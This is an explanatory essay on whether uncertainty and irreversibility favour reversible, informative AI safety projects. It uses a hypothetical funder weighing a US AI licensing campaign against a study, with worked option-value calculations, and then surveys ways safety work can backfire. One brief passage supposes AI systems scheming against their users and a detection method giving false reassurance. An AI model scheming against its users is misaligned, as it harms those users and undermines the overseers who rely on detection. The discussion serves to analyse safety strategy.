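# Option value and irreversibility as reasons to prefer reversible AI safety work

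## What is the case for preferring safety work that can be undone?

AI safety work aims to lower the chance of artificial intelligence causing serious harm. Some of it is technical, such as testing a model for dangerous abilities before its release, and some is political or organizational, such as drafting laws or founding institutes. But a project can speed up what its backers hoped to slow, or turn people against an idea by presenting it badly, and some of these effects are hard to reverse. One response is that people who are unsure whether a project does good should lean towards work they could later undo and work that teaches them something. This reasoning comes from the economics of irreversible decisions.

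A funder in the United States might have money for only one of two projects. One is a national campaign for a law that would require companies to get a licence to build or release the most capable AI models. The other is a six-month study of how such a law would work in practice, including which models it would cover and how companies might get around it. *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, a brief on American policy by the campaign group ControlAI, gives an idea of what the law could contain. A developer would need a training licence for any model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Data centres and cloud providers above a certain capacity would need a compute licence and would have to know who their customers are. A firm that builds on a licensed model would need an application licence and would have to declare the purpose.

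Bills of this kind are already before Congress. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed banning artificial superintelligence and pausing the most advanced development until a new federal department had written safety rules. Developers would then need federal approval before deploying an advanced system, as Cappelletti reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Both chambers' versions went to committee, and neither has become law, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. President Trump had taken a different approach in June. The White House's executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) directs officials to design a voluntary scheme for early government access to the strongest models, and it expressly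 gives no authority for mandatory licensing.

People disagree about whether a licensing law would do good. Sexton argues in *Check Before Launch* (2026) that going without mandatory vetting is dangerous. The United States vets cars and medicines before they reach the public, but vetting of AI models is voluntary, and the office in charge has a budget of $15 million, too little to assess models systematically. The libertarian Cato Institute expects that a regulator modelled on the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines, would fall under the influence of the companies it regulates and punish firms that are out of political favour.

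If Cato is right and the funder pays for the campaign believing it helps, the funder has made a sign error, which means believing that a project does good overall when it does harm, or the reverse. A funder also makes a sign error by staying out because Cato sounded convincing, when licensing would have prevented a disaster.

### Option value and reversibility

Option value is the expected worth of keeping a choice available for later. A person who may never visit Sequoia National Park can still have reason to support a tax for its upkeep, because they might want to go some day. *Hard-to-reverse decisions destroy option value* (Schubert and Garfinkel, 2017) takes this stock example from economics and applies the idea to effective altruism, a movement of people trying to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers.

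They define the reversibility of a group's decision to leave state A for state B as one divided by the direct cost of getting back from B to A. If there is no way back, the cost is infinite and the reversibility is zero. Direct cost covers the switch itself and leaves out whatever one gives up by switching. For example, the direct costs of returning a built-up part of Sequoia to wilderness would include demolition and replanting, but not the lost tax revenue from the displaced businesses.

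Schubert and Garfinkel's example of a movement turning political shows why the direction of a change matters. A movement with no party allegiance can easily acquire one by allying itself with a party, but it may then struggle to regain its old reputation. An apolitical movement therefore keeps most of the options a political one has, such as working with an influential activist group, while a political movement has in practice lost the chance to recruit from all sides. Similarly, a small movement can try to grow, but shrinking a large one without serious damage is presumably very difficult. They offer these cases as illustrations and grant that people may reasonably disagree about how reversible each one is.

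One weakness of the 2017 definition is that it considers only the resources needed for a complete return. In *Persistence and reversibility of wild animal welfare interventions*, Eckerström Liedholm proposes measuring the share of an action's effects that would be worth reversing, given the resources that reversal takes. Someone who spills flour on the floor can sweep up most of it in a minute but will never find the last speck. The spill is close to irreversible under the 2017 definition but largely reversible under Eckerström Liedholm's, which is surely the more useful verdict. For a choice like the funder's, it matters both how easily and how fully one can undo the effects, so reversibility is a matter of degree. Even a full return doesn't undo harm already done, such as the harm from four years under a bad licensing law that Congress then repeals.

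In *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments*, Michael Aird (posting as MichaelA, 2023) noted that when people stop an activity, its effects may fade on their own or someone may have to work to reverse them. In his example, advocates bring an issue to politicians' attention because they think doing so is 60% likely to be good, 20% likely to be neutral and 20% likely to be bad. They later decide it was bad and stop. The issue may then slip down the agenda as other issues take priority. Or it may stay high on the agenda but would have got there a little later anyway, in which case the advocates' effect shrinks over time even though the issue remains prominent.

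They could also tell the people they persuaded why they have changed their minds. Aird expected such active reversal to matter less than fading, because the methods that came to mind either seemed unlikely to achieve much or involved something like misleading people.

Events could well overtake the funder's campaign in this way. Cappelletti describes possible presidential candidates rushing out AI proposals within a few weeks of one another, so attention to licensing may rise whether or not the funder pays for the campaign. The campaign would then do less harm if licensing is a mistake, but also less good if it isn't.

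### The argument, step by step

With these terms the case for reversible safety work takes three premises and a conclusion.

1. **Safety work may well do harm.** The dispute over licensing is one example. It is less clear how the chance of harm bears on the conclusion: a higher chance might strengthen the case for a cautious first step, or it might just be a reason to drop the project altogether.
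2. **People will learn more about whether the work helps or harms.** This fails if the only way to learn is to go ahead. It also fails if the evidence comes too late, or reaches nobody who is able and willing to act on it.
3. **Some projects cannot be undone, or only at great cost.** The test here is the record of research projects, organizations, laws and public campaigns, and of what happened when people tried to wind them up or turn them round.
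4. **So reversible, informative projects deserve a premium.** A funder should sometimes choose them over projects that look somewhat better on present evidence but allow no way back. The size of the premium depends on how one values the ability to change course and on what is lost by holding back, including chances that do not come again. A large commitment with a built-in exit might earn part of it.

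The argument needs all of its premises. If the funder were certain that licensing does good, being able to reverse it would be worth nothing. Schubert and Garfinkel point out that the same is true for someone who is deeply uncertain and will never learn anything more, because they will never have a reason to reverse course. Reversibility is worth most when people are unsure now and expect to be less unsure later. The OECD, an association of mostly wealthy countries, sets the same condition in its guidance on cost-benefit analysis. Analysts can adjust the usual decision rule for uncertainty and irreversibility, provided there is also an opportunity to gather new information.

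The premium on reversibility can also be outweighed. Schubert and Garfinkel define a strategy's "core expected value" as what it is worth if one never switches out of it, and they accept that a large enough core expected value overrides any concern about reversibility. If a licensing law were very likely to prevent a catastrophe, the difficulty of repealing it would be a poor reason not to pass it.

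### Committing, waiting and trying something small

The funder can keep its options open in two ways, which are often conflated. It could hold on to the money and watch how the bills fare and what comes of the White House's voluntary scheme, or it could pay for the study. Both leave the campaign more or less available. The study costs more than waiting, but it may answer questions that the funder couldn't answer by watching events. Reasons not to launch the campaign today aren't enough to choose between the two.

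Aird notes that delay can beat acting now only if the decision will be better informed later or the action will become more beneficial. Someone who expects to face the same choice with the same information should act now, if the action looks good. The study helps with this decision only if some possible finding would change what the funder does next. If the funder would back the campaign whatever the researchers reported, the study wastes half a year as far as this decision goes.

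A pilot also differs somewhat from a study. It is a small version of a project, run mainly to learn whether the large version would help or harm. Aird describes a pilot as having less upside than the full action but also being less risky or easier to reverse. A licensing campaign in a single state would be a pilot. It might show how voters and companies respond to the campaign, but little about whether the licences would make AI safer. The six-month study would do roughly the reverse, so a funder would learn more from the pilot if they fear a political backlash and more from the study if they fear a badly designed law.

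### Small, reversible and informative

The study is small, easy to abandon and informative, but these are separate properties, and even a very large measure can be reversible. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) describes a 269-page federal bill that would put independent auditors into the largest AI companies every six months and stop states from regulating how developers build AI systems. The auditing and transparency rules and the freeze on state powers would lapse after three years unless Congress renewed them. Ending them would not require a repeal vote, although some effects could outlast the provisions. Pigeon birth control is a clearer example. Eckerström Liedholm explains that breeding resumes a few days after people stop feeding the birds the drug, so a city could treat its entire flock and still reverse the decision.

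Even a small act can be irreversible. A guest who tells the guest of honour about a surprise party spoils the surprise for everyone. Schubert and Garfinkel take this example from work on the unilateralist's curse, the tendency of a group's least cautious member to decide for the rest. Similarly, a small safety project could publish a dangerous detail and be unable to take it back.

Reversible work is also not always more informative than work that lasts. A donor can easily cancel a monthly donation to an advocacy group, but after two years may know no more about whether licensing helps than on the first day. By contrast, the US drug approval system has lasted, and regulators learned a great deal from running it. Carpenter (2024), in *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, recounts that in 1938 the United States began requiring approval of new medicines before sale. Regulators'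 experience with safety reviews then built up much of the evidence and method for judging whether drugs work, before Congress required proof of effectiveness in 1962.

In a preliminary draft, Carpenter suggests that AI rules may stay easier to reverse than drug rules for a good while, because AI does not yet have an equivalent of the network of laboratories, professions and companies that grew up around the FDA. Carpenter treats this as a question for research and warns against assuming it. If it is right, a licensing law would be less drastic, at least in its early years, than the comparison with the FDA suggests.

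A project's small size is therefore not in itself a reason to prefer it. A funder who picks the cheapest project, assuming that little can go wrong, may end up with one that cannot be undone or one that produces no new information.

### Is the point a tautology?

Ryan Carey objected that the title of Schubert and Garfinkel's post, "Hard-to-reverse decisions destroy option value", is true but tautological. A later note on the post repeats the objection and raises the opposite concern, that people will worry so much about irreversibility that they leave money unspent that could do a great deal of good. Carey's point is fair as a criticism of the title, since it follows from the meaning of the words that the option to go back is worth less when going back is hard.

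The essay lists thirteen considerations, several of which are claims that could turn out false. One is that people tend to know least about the steps that are hardest to reverse, because they know most about strategies they have already tried and usually have not taken such steps before. These are also the steps that most need good evidence. There are exceptions, since one can learn from others who went first. Another claim is that people are overconfident and therefore underestimate how many options a decision closes off. The essay also offers a practical rule that bears on the funder's choice, which is that, other things equal, the harder a step is to reverse, the more one should research and test it beforehand.

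Their least obvious point is that a movement with recurring opportunities to take an irreversible step will almost certainly take it if the movement lasts long enough and the chance of taking the step never falls below a fixed minimum. If that minimum is p in each period, the probability of having held off for n periods is at most (1 − p)^n, which shrinks towards zero as n grows. At 2% a year, the chance of holding off for a century is at most about 13%.

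Schubert and Garfinkel had social movements in mind, but legislatures also get recurring opportunities, and supporters of licensing can reintroduce a bill in every new Congress. A funder who turns down the campaign this year keeps their own money uncommitted, but others could still get a licensing law passed. If a law will pass eventually, a study of how to write it may be useful even to someone who opposes it.

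## How do economists value the ability to change course?

Economists first worked out the funder's problem, whether to launch now or keep the choice open, when studying whether to develop wild land. A government that leaves a valley alone this year can still develop it next year, but once it has built there it can't get the wilderness back, and nobody yet knows what the wilderness will be worth. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, showed that uncertainty can, in important cases, lower the net benefit of an activity with environmental costs. An efficient policy will then generally restrict the activity somewhat.

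Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, reached a similar result the same year, using the example of a proposed ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. A planner who doesn't know what the forests are worth might average the possible values and treat the result as certain. Henry proved that planners who do this make irreversible decisions too often, even if they don't particularly dislike risk. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, remarks that this shortcut may seem irrational, but that generations of cost-benefit analysts, including Fisher, have used it.

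The shortcut ignores that a planner who waits can respond to news. Arrow and Fisher called the missing amount quasi-option value, the extra value of postponing an irreversible act that comes from being able to use information that arrives in the meantime. They added "quasi" because economists already used "option value" for a different quantity, which depends on people's dislike of risk and can be negative. Quasi-option value is never negative and doesn't depend on disliking risk. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, related it to the ordinary value of information. Quasi-option value is the value of future information to someone who has held off from acting, which can differ from its value to someone still free to act now.

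People given such a choice in a laboratory tend to follow Henry's advice. In Rauchs and Willinger's *Experimental Evidence on the Irreversibility Effect* (1996), subjects who expected more information before a later decision took less irreversible positions at the start. The experimenters controlled how much information subjects would receive, which nobody does for a funder.

A separate line of work came from finance. A firm that could build a factory holds something like a call option, which is the right, but not the obligation, to buy a share at a set price. Building the factory uses up the option. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck popularized this "real options" approach in their 1994 book *Investment Under Uncertainty*.

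Their best-known example is a factory that costs 1,600 and makes one widget per period forever. A widget sells for 200 today. Next period the price will move to 100 or 300, with equal probability, and stay there. At an interest rate of 10%, building now is worth 600. But *Dixit-Pindyck and Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry Option Concepts in a Finance Framework* (2015) puts the value of waiting a period, and building only if the price rises, at 773. So the firm should wait, even though building today would be a good investment.

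Fisher argued in 1997 that quasi-option value, from environmental economics, is the same as Dixit and Pindyck's option value, from the financial tradition. Mensink and Requate found a mistake in that argument in 2005, and Fisher conceded that the two values are equal only in special cases. For the widget factory, quasi-option value is 227 and Dixit and Pindyck's value is 173.

### The campaign in two periods

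*What's the Option?* (Traeger 2013) puts both values into one small model. A decision-maker chooses whether to act now (x₁ = 1) or hold off (x₁ = 0), then faces the same choice later (x₂). Acting now is irreversible, so x₁ = 1 forces x₂ = 1. The total benefit is u₁(x₁) + u₂(x₁, x₂, θ), where u₁ is the benefit now, u₂ is the benefit later, and θ is whatever is unknown today but known before the later choice.

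For the funder, θ is whether the licensing campaign helps or harms. Suppose, using made-up figures, that the campaign has a 60% chance of doing 100 units of good and a 40% chance of doing 80 units of harm, and that doing nothing is worth zero. The units can measure anything the funder cares about, after subtracting the money spent. A later campaign would change less, so delay multiplies both outcomes by 0.8. During the delay, the funder learns which outcome it would get.

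We then calculate four values. E is the average over the possible states, weighted by their probabilities, and "max" is the better of the two later choices.

| What the funder does | Traeger's formula | Value for the campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Launches now | V(act) = u₁(1) + E[u₂(1, 1, θ)] | 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 80 = 28 |
| Never launches | V(never) = u₁(0) + E[u₂(0, 0, θ)] | 0 |
| Postpones and gets no news | V(postpone) = u₁(0) + max E[u₂(0, x₂, θ)] | 0.6 × 80 − 0.4 × 64 = 22.4 |
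| Postpones and learns the sign | V(learn) = u₁(0) + E[max u₂(0, x₂, θ)] | 0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 0 = 48 |

The formulas for postponing with and without news differ only in the order of E and max. Without news, the funder must choose one action for both states, so it averages first and then picks the better action. With news, it picks the better action in each state and then averages. It launches if the campaign would help and stays out if the campaign would harm, which replaces a loss of 64 with zero. News can't lower the average, because the funder could always ignore it.

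Traeger builds the measures of a project's worth and of its option values from these quantities:

- **Net present value (NPV)** = V(act) − V(never) = 28. This is the usual verdict on a project when the only choice is now or never.
- **Quasi-option value (QOV)** = V(learn) − V(postpone) = 48 − 22.4 = 25.6. It is what the news adds for a funder who has already held off.
- **Simple option value (SOV)** = V(postpone) − V(never) = 22.4. It is what a funder who has held off gains from still being able to launch, even with no news at all.
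- **Dixit-Pindyck option value (DPOV)** = max{V(act), V(learn)} − max{V(act), V(never)} = 48 − 28 = 20. It is what the chance to wait and learn adds to the better of launching now and never launching.

The rule is to act now only if NPV > QOV + SOV. When the two option values are added, V(postpone) cancels out and leaves V(learn) − V(never), so the rule is equivalent to comparing acting now with waiting and learning. For the campaign, acting now is worth 28 and waiting and learning is worth 48, so the funder should wait.

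The comparison also has to include the simple option value, which is easy to leave out. A funder who doesn't launch the campaign today can still launch it later, and that alone is worth 22.4, so waiting doesn't give up the whole NPV of 28. A funder who subtracted only the quasi-option value of 25.6 from the NPV would get 2.4 and wrongly launch at once.

The Dixit-Pindyck value gives a simpler test. Waiting is better if the value is positive. If it is zero, the ordinary rule applies, and acting is worthwhile when the NPV is positive. Traeger therefore thinks this value is likely to be the more straightforward guide to the decision, while the other pair shows more of what is at stake.

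The two values also give the most a funder should pay for a study in two different situations. Suppose the funder can learn the sign only by paying for the six-month study, which is always right. A funder who couldn't launch for six months anyway should pay up to 25.6 for the study, but one who could launch today should pay at most 20, because ordering the study also means giving up a launch worth 28. This example illustrates the condition that Hanemann noticed in quasi-option value.

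This argument for waiting would fail if the campaign were fully reversible. Suppose the funder could launch now, learn whether the campaign helps or harms, and, if it harms, cancel it and undo all the harm. Launching now would be worth 0.6 × 100 = 60, and waiting would only lose time. The example also assumes independent learning, meaning that information arrives whether or not the project goes ahead. If information comes only from making an irreversible commitment, the case for waiting can disappear, as Charlier shows for the release of genetically modified organisms in *Effet irréversibilité et information endogène*.

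### The bad news principle

The quasi-option value of 25.6 also equals the chance of harm times the size of the harm after the delay, 0.4 × 64. On present evidence, the funder would go ahead with a postponed campaign, so only bad news can change the decision, by leading the funder to cancel the campaign.

Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, turns this into a rule that investors should commit only if the loss from delay exceeds the chance that news will reveal the commitment to be a mistake, multiplied by the expected size of that mistake. Without news, the funder would lose 5.6 by delaying (28 minus 22.4). The chance of a mistake times its expected size is 25.6, so waiting is better by 20, as before.

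*More on Bernanke's "Bad News Principle"* (Maoz, 2004) restates the principle that Bernanke published in 1983: for a given return today, an investor's willingness to invest now depends only on how severe the bad news could be, not on how good the good news could be. The size of the possible gain doesn't matter because someone who waits for good news and then invests collects the same profits from that point on as someone who invested at the start. Those profits cancel out when the investor compares the two plans, so the plans differ only in what happens before the good news arrives, or if it never does.

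The cancelling is exact when the cost of delay doesn't depend on how well the project does. Suppose delay added a flat 10 to the campaign's cost but didn't shrink its effects. Launching now would still be worth 28, and waiting would be worth 0.6 × (100 − 10) = 54, which is better by 26. If the possible gain were 10,000 instead of 100, launching now would be worth 5,968 and waiting would be worth 5,994, which is still better by 26.

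By contrast, a campaign certain to do 5 units of good should start today, because nothing learned later could make starting it a mistake. For this reason, Bernanke calls net present value (NPV) an unreliable guide to irreversible commitments. An investor may be right to start a project with a small positive NPV and defer one with an enormous NPV.

In the funder's actual example, delay reduces the campaign's effect by a fifth, so a larger possible gain is a stronger reason to launch early because more would be lost by waiting. Only the possibility of harm can still make waiting worthwhile.

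According to Maoz, a regulation or tax that applies only when profits are very high lowers a project's value but needn't change the profit level at which a firm decides to enter. This is because a firm deciding whether to enter now weighs what could go wrong before profits reach that range.

The analysis so far applies to projects that look good on present evidence. If the campaign had a negative NPV, nobody following the ordinary rule would launch it today, and only good news could change that decision. The quasi-option value would then be the expected gain from launching later. The general formula in the 2015 finance paper covers both cases. In the funder's terms, quasi-option value is the smaller of the expected harm avoided by cancelling after bad news and the expected gain from launching after good news. For the campaign these are 25.6 and 48, so its quasi-option value is 25.6.

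#### How easily news could change the estimate

Two funders can agree on the chance that a campaign will help but differ in how much new evidence would change their estimates. Bernanke illustrates this with an urn. The share of white marbles is an investor's estimate of the chance that a project will do well, and each new observation adds a white marble if it is favourable or a black one if it is unfavourable. A funder with three white marbles and two black ones puts the campaign's chance of helping at 60%, as does a funder with 60 white and 40 black. One unfavourable observation lowers the first funder's estimate to 50%, while the second's stays above 59%. In Bernanke's model, investors with fewer marbles make smaller irreversible investments for the same estimate, because they stand to learn more soon.

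Uncertainty can delay two opposite projects at once. Bernanke imagines an energy-importing country whose suppliers have just formed a cartel. Firms will want machines that save energy if the cartel lasts, and machines that use more energy if it collapses. Investment can stop altogether while firms wait to find out, even though both kinds of machine seem to offer better returns than holding cash. Similarly, a funder who can't tell whether mandatory licensing or a voluntary scheme would work better may be right to wait before backing either, even if each looks better than nothing.

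### Quasi-option value when acting now is right

Acting now can be better than waiting even when the quasi-option value is positive. Suppose the licensing campaign would do 300 units of good if it helped, with everything else as before. Launching now would be worth 0.6 × 300 − 0.4 × 80 = 148, while waiting and learning would be worth 0.6 × 240 = 144, so the funder should launch. The quasi-option value is still 25.6, because the harm the funder could avoid by learning first hasn't changed. The simple option value has risen to 118.4, and the two add up to 144, which is less than the NPV of 148. The Dixit-Pindyck value is zero, because the option to wait adds nothing to the value of launching now.

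Traeger gives a similar example. A project costs 1 and pays back either 4 or nothing, with equal chances, so its expected net value today is 1. Postponing it multiplies both the cost and the payoff by a discount factor β, which is below one. The quasi-option value is β/2, and the simple option value is β. Their sum is the value of waiting, which exceeds the value of going ahead today only if β is above two thirds. If β is 0.6, waiting is worth 0.9, so the decision-maker should go ahead even though the quasi-option value is positive, at 0.3.

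Showing that a project has option value is therefore not enough to justify delaying it. Quasi-option value stays positive as long as new information could change a postponed decision. That can be true of an urgent project as well as one that could easily wait, and to tell them apart we need to know how much we would lose by waiting.

### Commitments of different sizes

So far, the funder could launch only the whole campaign or none of it. When a choice is all-or-nothing, the prospect of better information can only favour waiting, as Epstein (1980) proves in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*. Information is of no use to someone who has already committed everything, so better information raises the value of waiting without changing the value of acting now.

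The same conclusion holds if the funder can split the campaign, provided that its effects are proportional to its size. If the funder launches half now and decides about the other half after learning whether the campaign helps or harms, the expected result is 14 + 24 = 38, compared with 28 from launching everything now and 48 from waiting. Each part launched early lowers the expected total, so the funder should hold all of it back.

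But effects often don't grow in proportion to the size of an action. Suppose that launching a tenth of the campaign now would keep a coalition of supporters together, so that delay reduced the value of the rest by only a tenth instead of a fifth. The small launch would be worth 2.8 and the remaining nine tenths would be worth 0.6 × 90 × 0.9 = 48.6. The total is 51.4, slightly more than the value of delaying the whole campaign. The funder still shouldn't launch everything now, but the best amount to launch is no longer zero. Hanemann likewise found that some conclusions about quasi-option value change when a developer can choose among many levels of development.

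When the first step can vary in size, it is also harder to say how expecting to learn more should change it. Economists speak of a "precautionary effect" when someone who expects to learn more consumes less at the start. *Preferences Yielding the "Precautionary Effect"* (De Lara, 2018), following earlier work by Jones and Ostroy, explains this by adding a term to what the person maximizes: the value the better information will have after the first step. If that value shrinks as the first step gets larger, the person should take a smaller step. It shrinks to zero in an all-or-nothing choice, but in a divisible choice it may shrink, stay the same or grow.

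#### Epstein's condition

Epstein's theorem gives a test for whether better information favours a larger or smaller first step. The test depends on how much a slightly larger first step would add to the best result a person can expect from the later stage, given their first step and what they believe by then. If this amount is convex in those beliefs, meaning that its average over two different beliefs is at least as high as its value at the belief halfway between, better information favours a larger first step. If it is concave, meaning that the average is no higher than the value halfway, better information favours a smaller one. This is because better information spreads out the beliefs a person might end up with while leaving their average unchanged. If the amount is neither convex nor concave, the answer depends on the particular information.

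Epstein's example of farms and highways illustrates the condition. A planner decides how much farmland to leave unpaved now and can pave more later, but can't turn a road back into a farm. Suppose an extra acre of farmland will be worth either 10 more than a road or 10 less, with equal chances. If the planner learns nothing more before the later decision, the expected advantage of keeping the acre is zero. If the planner learns which case holds, they keep the acre in the good case and pave it in the bad one, so keeping it now is worth 0.5 × 10 = 5. An unpaved acre can't end up worth less than a road, because the planner can always pave it. This makes its later value convex in the planner's beliefs, so the planner should leave more farmland if better information is on the way.

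The condition gives a different result for saving. In another of Epstein's examples, a person divides their wealth between spending in three periods. Savings earn a known return at first and an uncertain one afterwards, and some information about the uncertain return arrives in between. Spending is irreversible, so the prospect of better information is a reason to save more now and have more to invest when it arrives. But better information will also help the person manage their savings, so they can worry less about the future and spend more today.

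Which of these is stronger depends on how much the person dislikes uneven spending. Epstein measures this with relative risk aversion, which is higher for people who gain little from extra money in periods when they are already well off. When relative risk aversion is below 1, better information leads to more saving. When it is exactly 1, better information doesn't change saving, and when it is above 1, better information leads to less saving and more irreversible spending.

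The difference can be small. Suppose a person has 100 to spend, a relative risk aversion of 2, no interest on the first round of saving and no preference for spending sooner. The second round is equally likely to quadruple their savings or cut them to a quarter. On Epstein's assumptions, they would spend about 28.9 in the first period if they expected no news, and about 29.7 if they expected to learn the return before the second round.

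A safety funder with a fixed endowment could be in a similar position if its projects in any one year had sharply diminishing returns. If it will soon learn which projects work, the money it holds back will achieve more, so it may be able to spend slightly more today. The licensing example doesn't have diminishing returns, because it just adds up gains and losses.

#### How often does the effect fail?

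Economists disagree about how much these exceptions matter. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, argue that the prospect of learning favours flexibility more widely than Epstein's results suggest. Epstein's condition is enough to determine the direction of the effect, but the effect can also hold when the condition isn't met. They consider the saving example a real but rather special exception. In their simulations, unwillingness to shift spending between periods caused the exception, even when they separated this from dislike of risk. If people just add up benefits over time, discounting later ones, the usual effect returns.

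De Lara is less optimistic about a general rule, because only a restricted class of preferences seems to guarantee the precautionary effect for every possible kind of information. Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), who used this theory to interpret the precautionary principle in environmental law, also found that whether the effect holds depends on people's attitudes to risk. The effect can still be common without being guaranteed. For the funder, it matters whether the usual assumptions describe its own choice, and they probably do when it is deciding whether to launch a single campaign.

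In another example that Narain and colleagues discuss, a firm has to order machines before it knows the price of its product but can hire workers afterwards. Epstein found that better information could lead the firm to order either more machines or fewer, which looks like another failure of the effect. Narain and colleagues reply that a small order isn't always the more flexible one, and that the firm chooses the more flexible order in both cases if flexibility is measured by the range of output it can reach later. If workers can easily do the work of machines, a firm with few machines can still expand by hiring. If they can't, the firm needs plenty of machines to be able to respond to a high price.

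Preserving the ability to change course can require larger commitments now. A funder that expects a study to report in six months may need people who can act on the findings, such as lawyers who can draft a bill or staff who know the congressional committees. If it could hire them quickly once the results were in, it should keep its commitments small for now. If they take a year to find and train, a better chance of learning from the study could be a reason to hire more of them today.

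## Does a higher chance of harm strengthen the case?

The 40% chance of harm in the licensing example is invented, but some people with long experience of AI safety give odds about as bad, or worse, for their own field. In *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer* (2025), a podcast interview by the careers advice organization 80,000 Hours, host Rob Wiblin asked whether a well-defined AI safety project is at least 60% likely to do good, or whether the odds are more like 51/49. Karnofsky, who cofounded the grantmaker Open Philanthropy and now works at the AI company Anthropic, thought the odds were worse than 51/49 and expected them to get closer to even as people discovered more considerations they had missed.

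Karnofsky was judging projects by their effect on billions of years of the future, and Wiblin accepted that 51/49 odds sounded realistic on that scale. Wiblin suggested odds of about 60/40 for work such as improving security or studying what happens inside AI models, if it is judged by its effects over the next 20 to 50 years. Karnofsky mostly agreed that such odds are more reasonable for narrower aims, but said that most people who go into AI safety have larger aims. He still thinks it is a great field to work in.

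A grantmaker at the Long-Term Future Fund, which pays for work on humanity's long-run prospects, was about as cautious. Speaking personally, they doubted that anyone could take an action with a high chance of being good for the long-term future, and put "high" at ">70%? >60%?". Those figures are a rough ceiling for the best projects, not an estimate for a typical one, and the grantmaker asked readers not to rely on the exact numbers. Schmied (2026), in *A brief list of ways AI safety efforts could be net negative*, puts the chance that AI safety work as a whole has done more good than harm so far at "maybe 60%", with very little confidence.

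All of these figures are personal judgements, not counts of how many past projects helped and how many did harm. A count would be difficult because it would require working out what would have happened without each project. The grantmaker admitted that the fund hadn't tracked its harmful grants well enough to identify the ten worst.

Wiblin's 60/40 split also leaves out the result he considers by far the most likely, that a given piece of work makes no difference in the end. If a campaign has a 90% chance of changing nothing, and the remaining 10% splits 60/40, its chance of doing harm is only 4%. In the licensing example, leaving aside the cost of the campaign itself, this would shrink every value to a tenth. Launching now would be worth 2.8, and waiting to learn whether the campaign helps or harms would be worth 4.8. Waiting is still better, but the most the funder should pay for a study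 that settles the question falls from 20 to 2.

### How safety work could do harm

The best-documented worry is that safety research makes AI more capable. *What just happened?*, an essay by a former OpenAI and DeepMind researcher, describes how people working on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend) helped to build the first popular chatbots. They developed reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model using people's judgements of its answers. OpenAI's testers preferred answers from a model trained this way to those from a model more than 100 times larger without this training. ChatGPT drew on the same work, and its launch brought many billions of dollars into AI.

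It is harder to say how much harm this did. Paul Christiano, who helped develop RLHF, thinks ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had trained it only on examples of good conversations. Christiano and others also argued that faster progress now would use up the easy improvements and make a sudden jump later less likely. The essay's author finds these defences unconvincing, but isn't confident that speeding up AI has been bad for the world overall. The history is good evidence that safety work can have very large side effects, but weaker evidence about whether those effects were harmful.

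Safety work can also speed up AI indirectly. Schmied mentions the people it trains, the money it attracts and the attention it draws to AI, and notes that AI safety activity contributed to the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic.

Another danger is false reassurance. In Karnofsky's example, researchers find a promising way to detect whether an AI system is scheming against its users. Others may then adopt it instead of a method that would have worked better. Even if it works, they may think they have solved more of the problem than they have and move on to other things.

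Completely solving one problem could have a similar effect. In *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025), Wei Dai calls a problem legible if company leaders and policymakers can understand it, and argues that they are unlikely to allow an AI system's release while such a problem is plainly unsolved. Solving it therefore brings the release forward and leaves less time for problems that leaders don't understand. Work on an obscure problem may do good at first but become harmful if leaders come to understand the problem, because solving it then removes a reason for delay while other obscure problems remain.

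Dai's argument depends on leaders holding back when they can see a problem. One commenter doubted that they do, pointing out that the US Defense Department announced a $200 million contract with the AI company xAI about a week after its chatbot, Grok, had called itself "MechaHitler". Dai also reports Christiano's counterargument that researchers may have to solve some of the legible problems before they can make progress on the obscure ones.

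#### Could safety measures do harm by working?

In *AI Safety* (2024), Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk, which would help her climb higher but wouldn't prevent the fall. It would be wrong to give it to her, because a fall now would break a few bones, but a fall from higher up could kill her.

Their argument about AI has four premises:

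1. A serious safety failure is certain to happen.
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect things to be.
3. We should expect AI to be more powerful at its first failure if we provide safety measures than if we don't.
4. We shouldn't do something if we expect it to make things worse.

The first premise is the easiest to doubt. Cappelen and colleagues defend it by arguing that every safety measure depends on fallible people and institutions, and that perfect safety requires precision while destruction does not. Even if safety kept pace with danger on average, a temporary lapse could cause a disaster. These are good reasons to think that nobody can rule out a failure, but they don't show that one is certain. Suppose a failure is certain without a safety measure, and the measure would triple the damage from any failure that still happened. The measure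 would reduce the expected damage only if it had a better than two-in-three chance of preventing failure. Few safety measures are likely to be that good, so the argument has some force even without certainty.

Cappelen and colleagues also consider the reply that a worse first accident might teach people more about preventing later ones. They answer that if chalk is bad for one climb, it is bad for every climb. This answer holds only if little of what people learn from one accident carries over to the next. They think this is likely because institutions are slow to adapt.

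The argument doesn't necessarily count against the funder's campaign, because a licensing law that held back the most powerful models might keep the climber closer to the ground, unlike chalk, which helps her get higher. Cappelen and colleagues themselves suggest that their view could support a ban on certain kinds of AI research or restrictions on hardware.

#### Political harms

A licensing campaign carries more political risk. It could lead to a badly designed law or turn people against regulating AI at all. Karnofsky thinks such polarization is a particular danger in AI because some coalition wants the opposite of whatever anyone is trying to do. In global health, by contrast, almost everyone wants fewer children to die of preventable diseases. We would need evidence from past campaigns to judge how often they provoke a backlash.

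Licensing could also concentrate power. Anthony DiGiovanni's *Quotes*, a collection of recent remarks on how safety work might backfire, includes the AI policy researcher Helen Toner's view that a few AI companies would be easier to regulate than many and could coordinate more easily, but that a very powerful technology would then be in very few hands.

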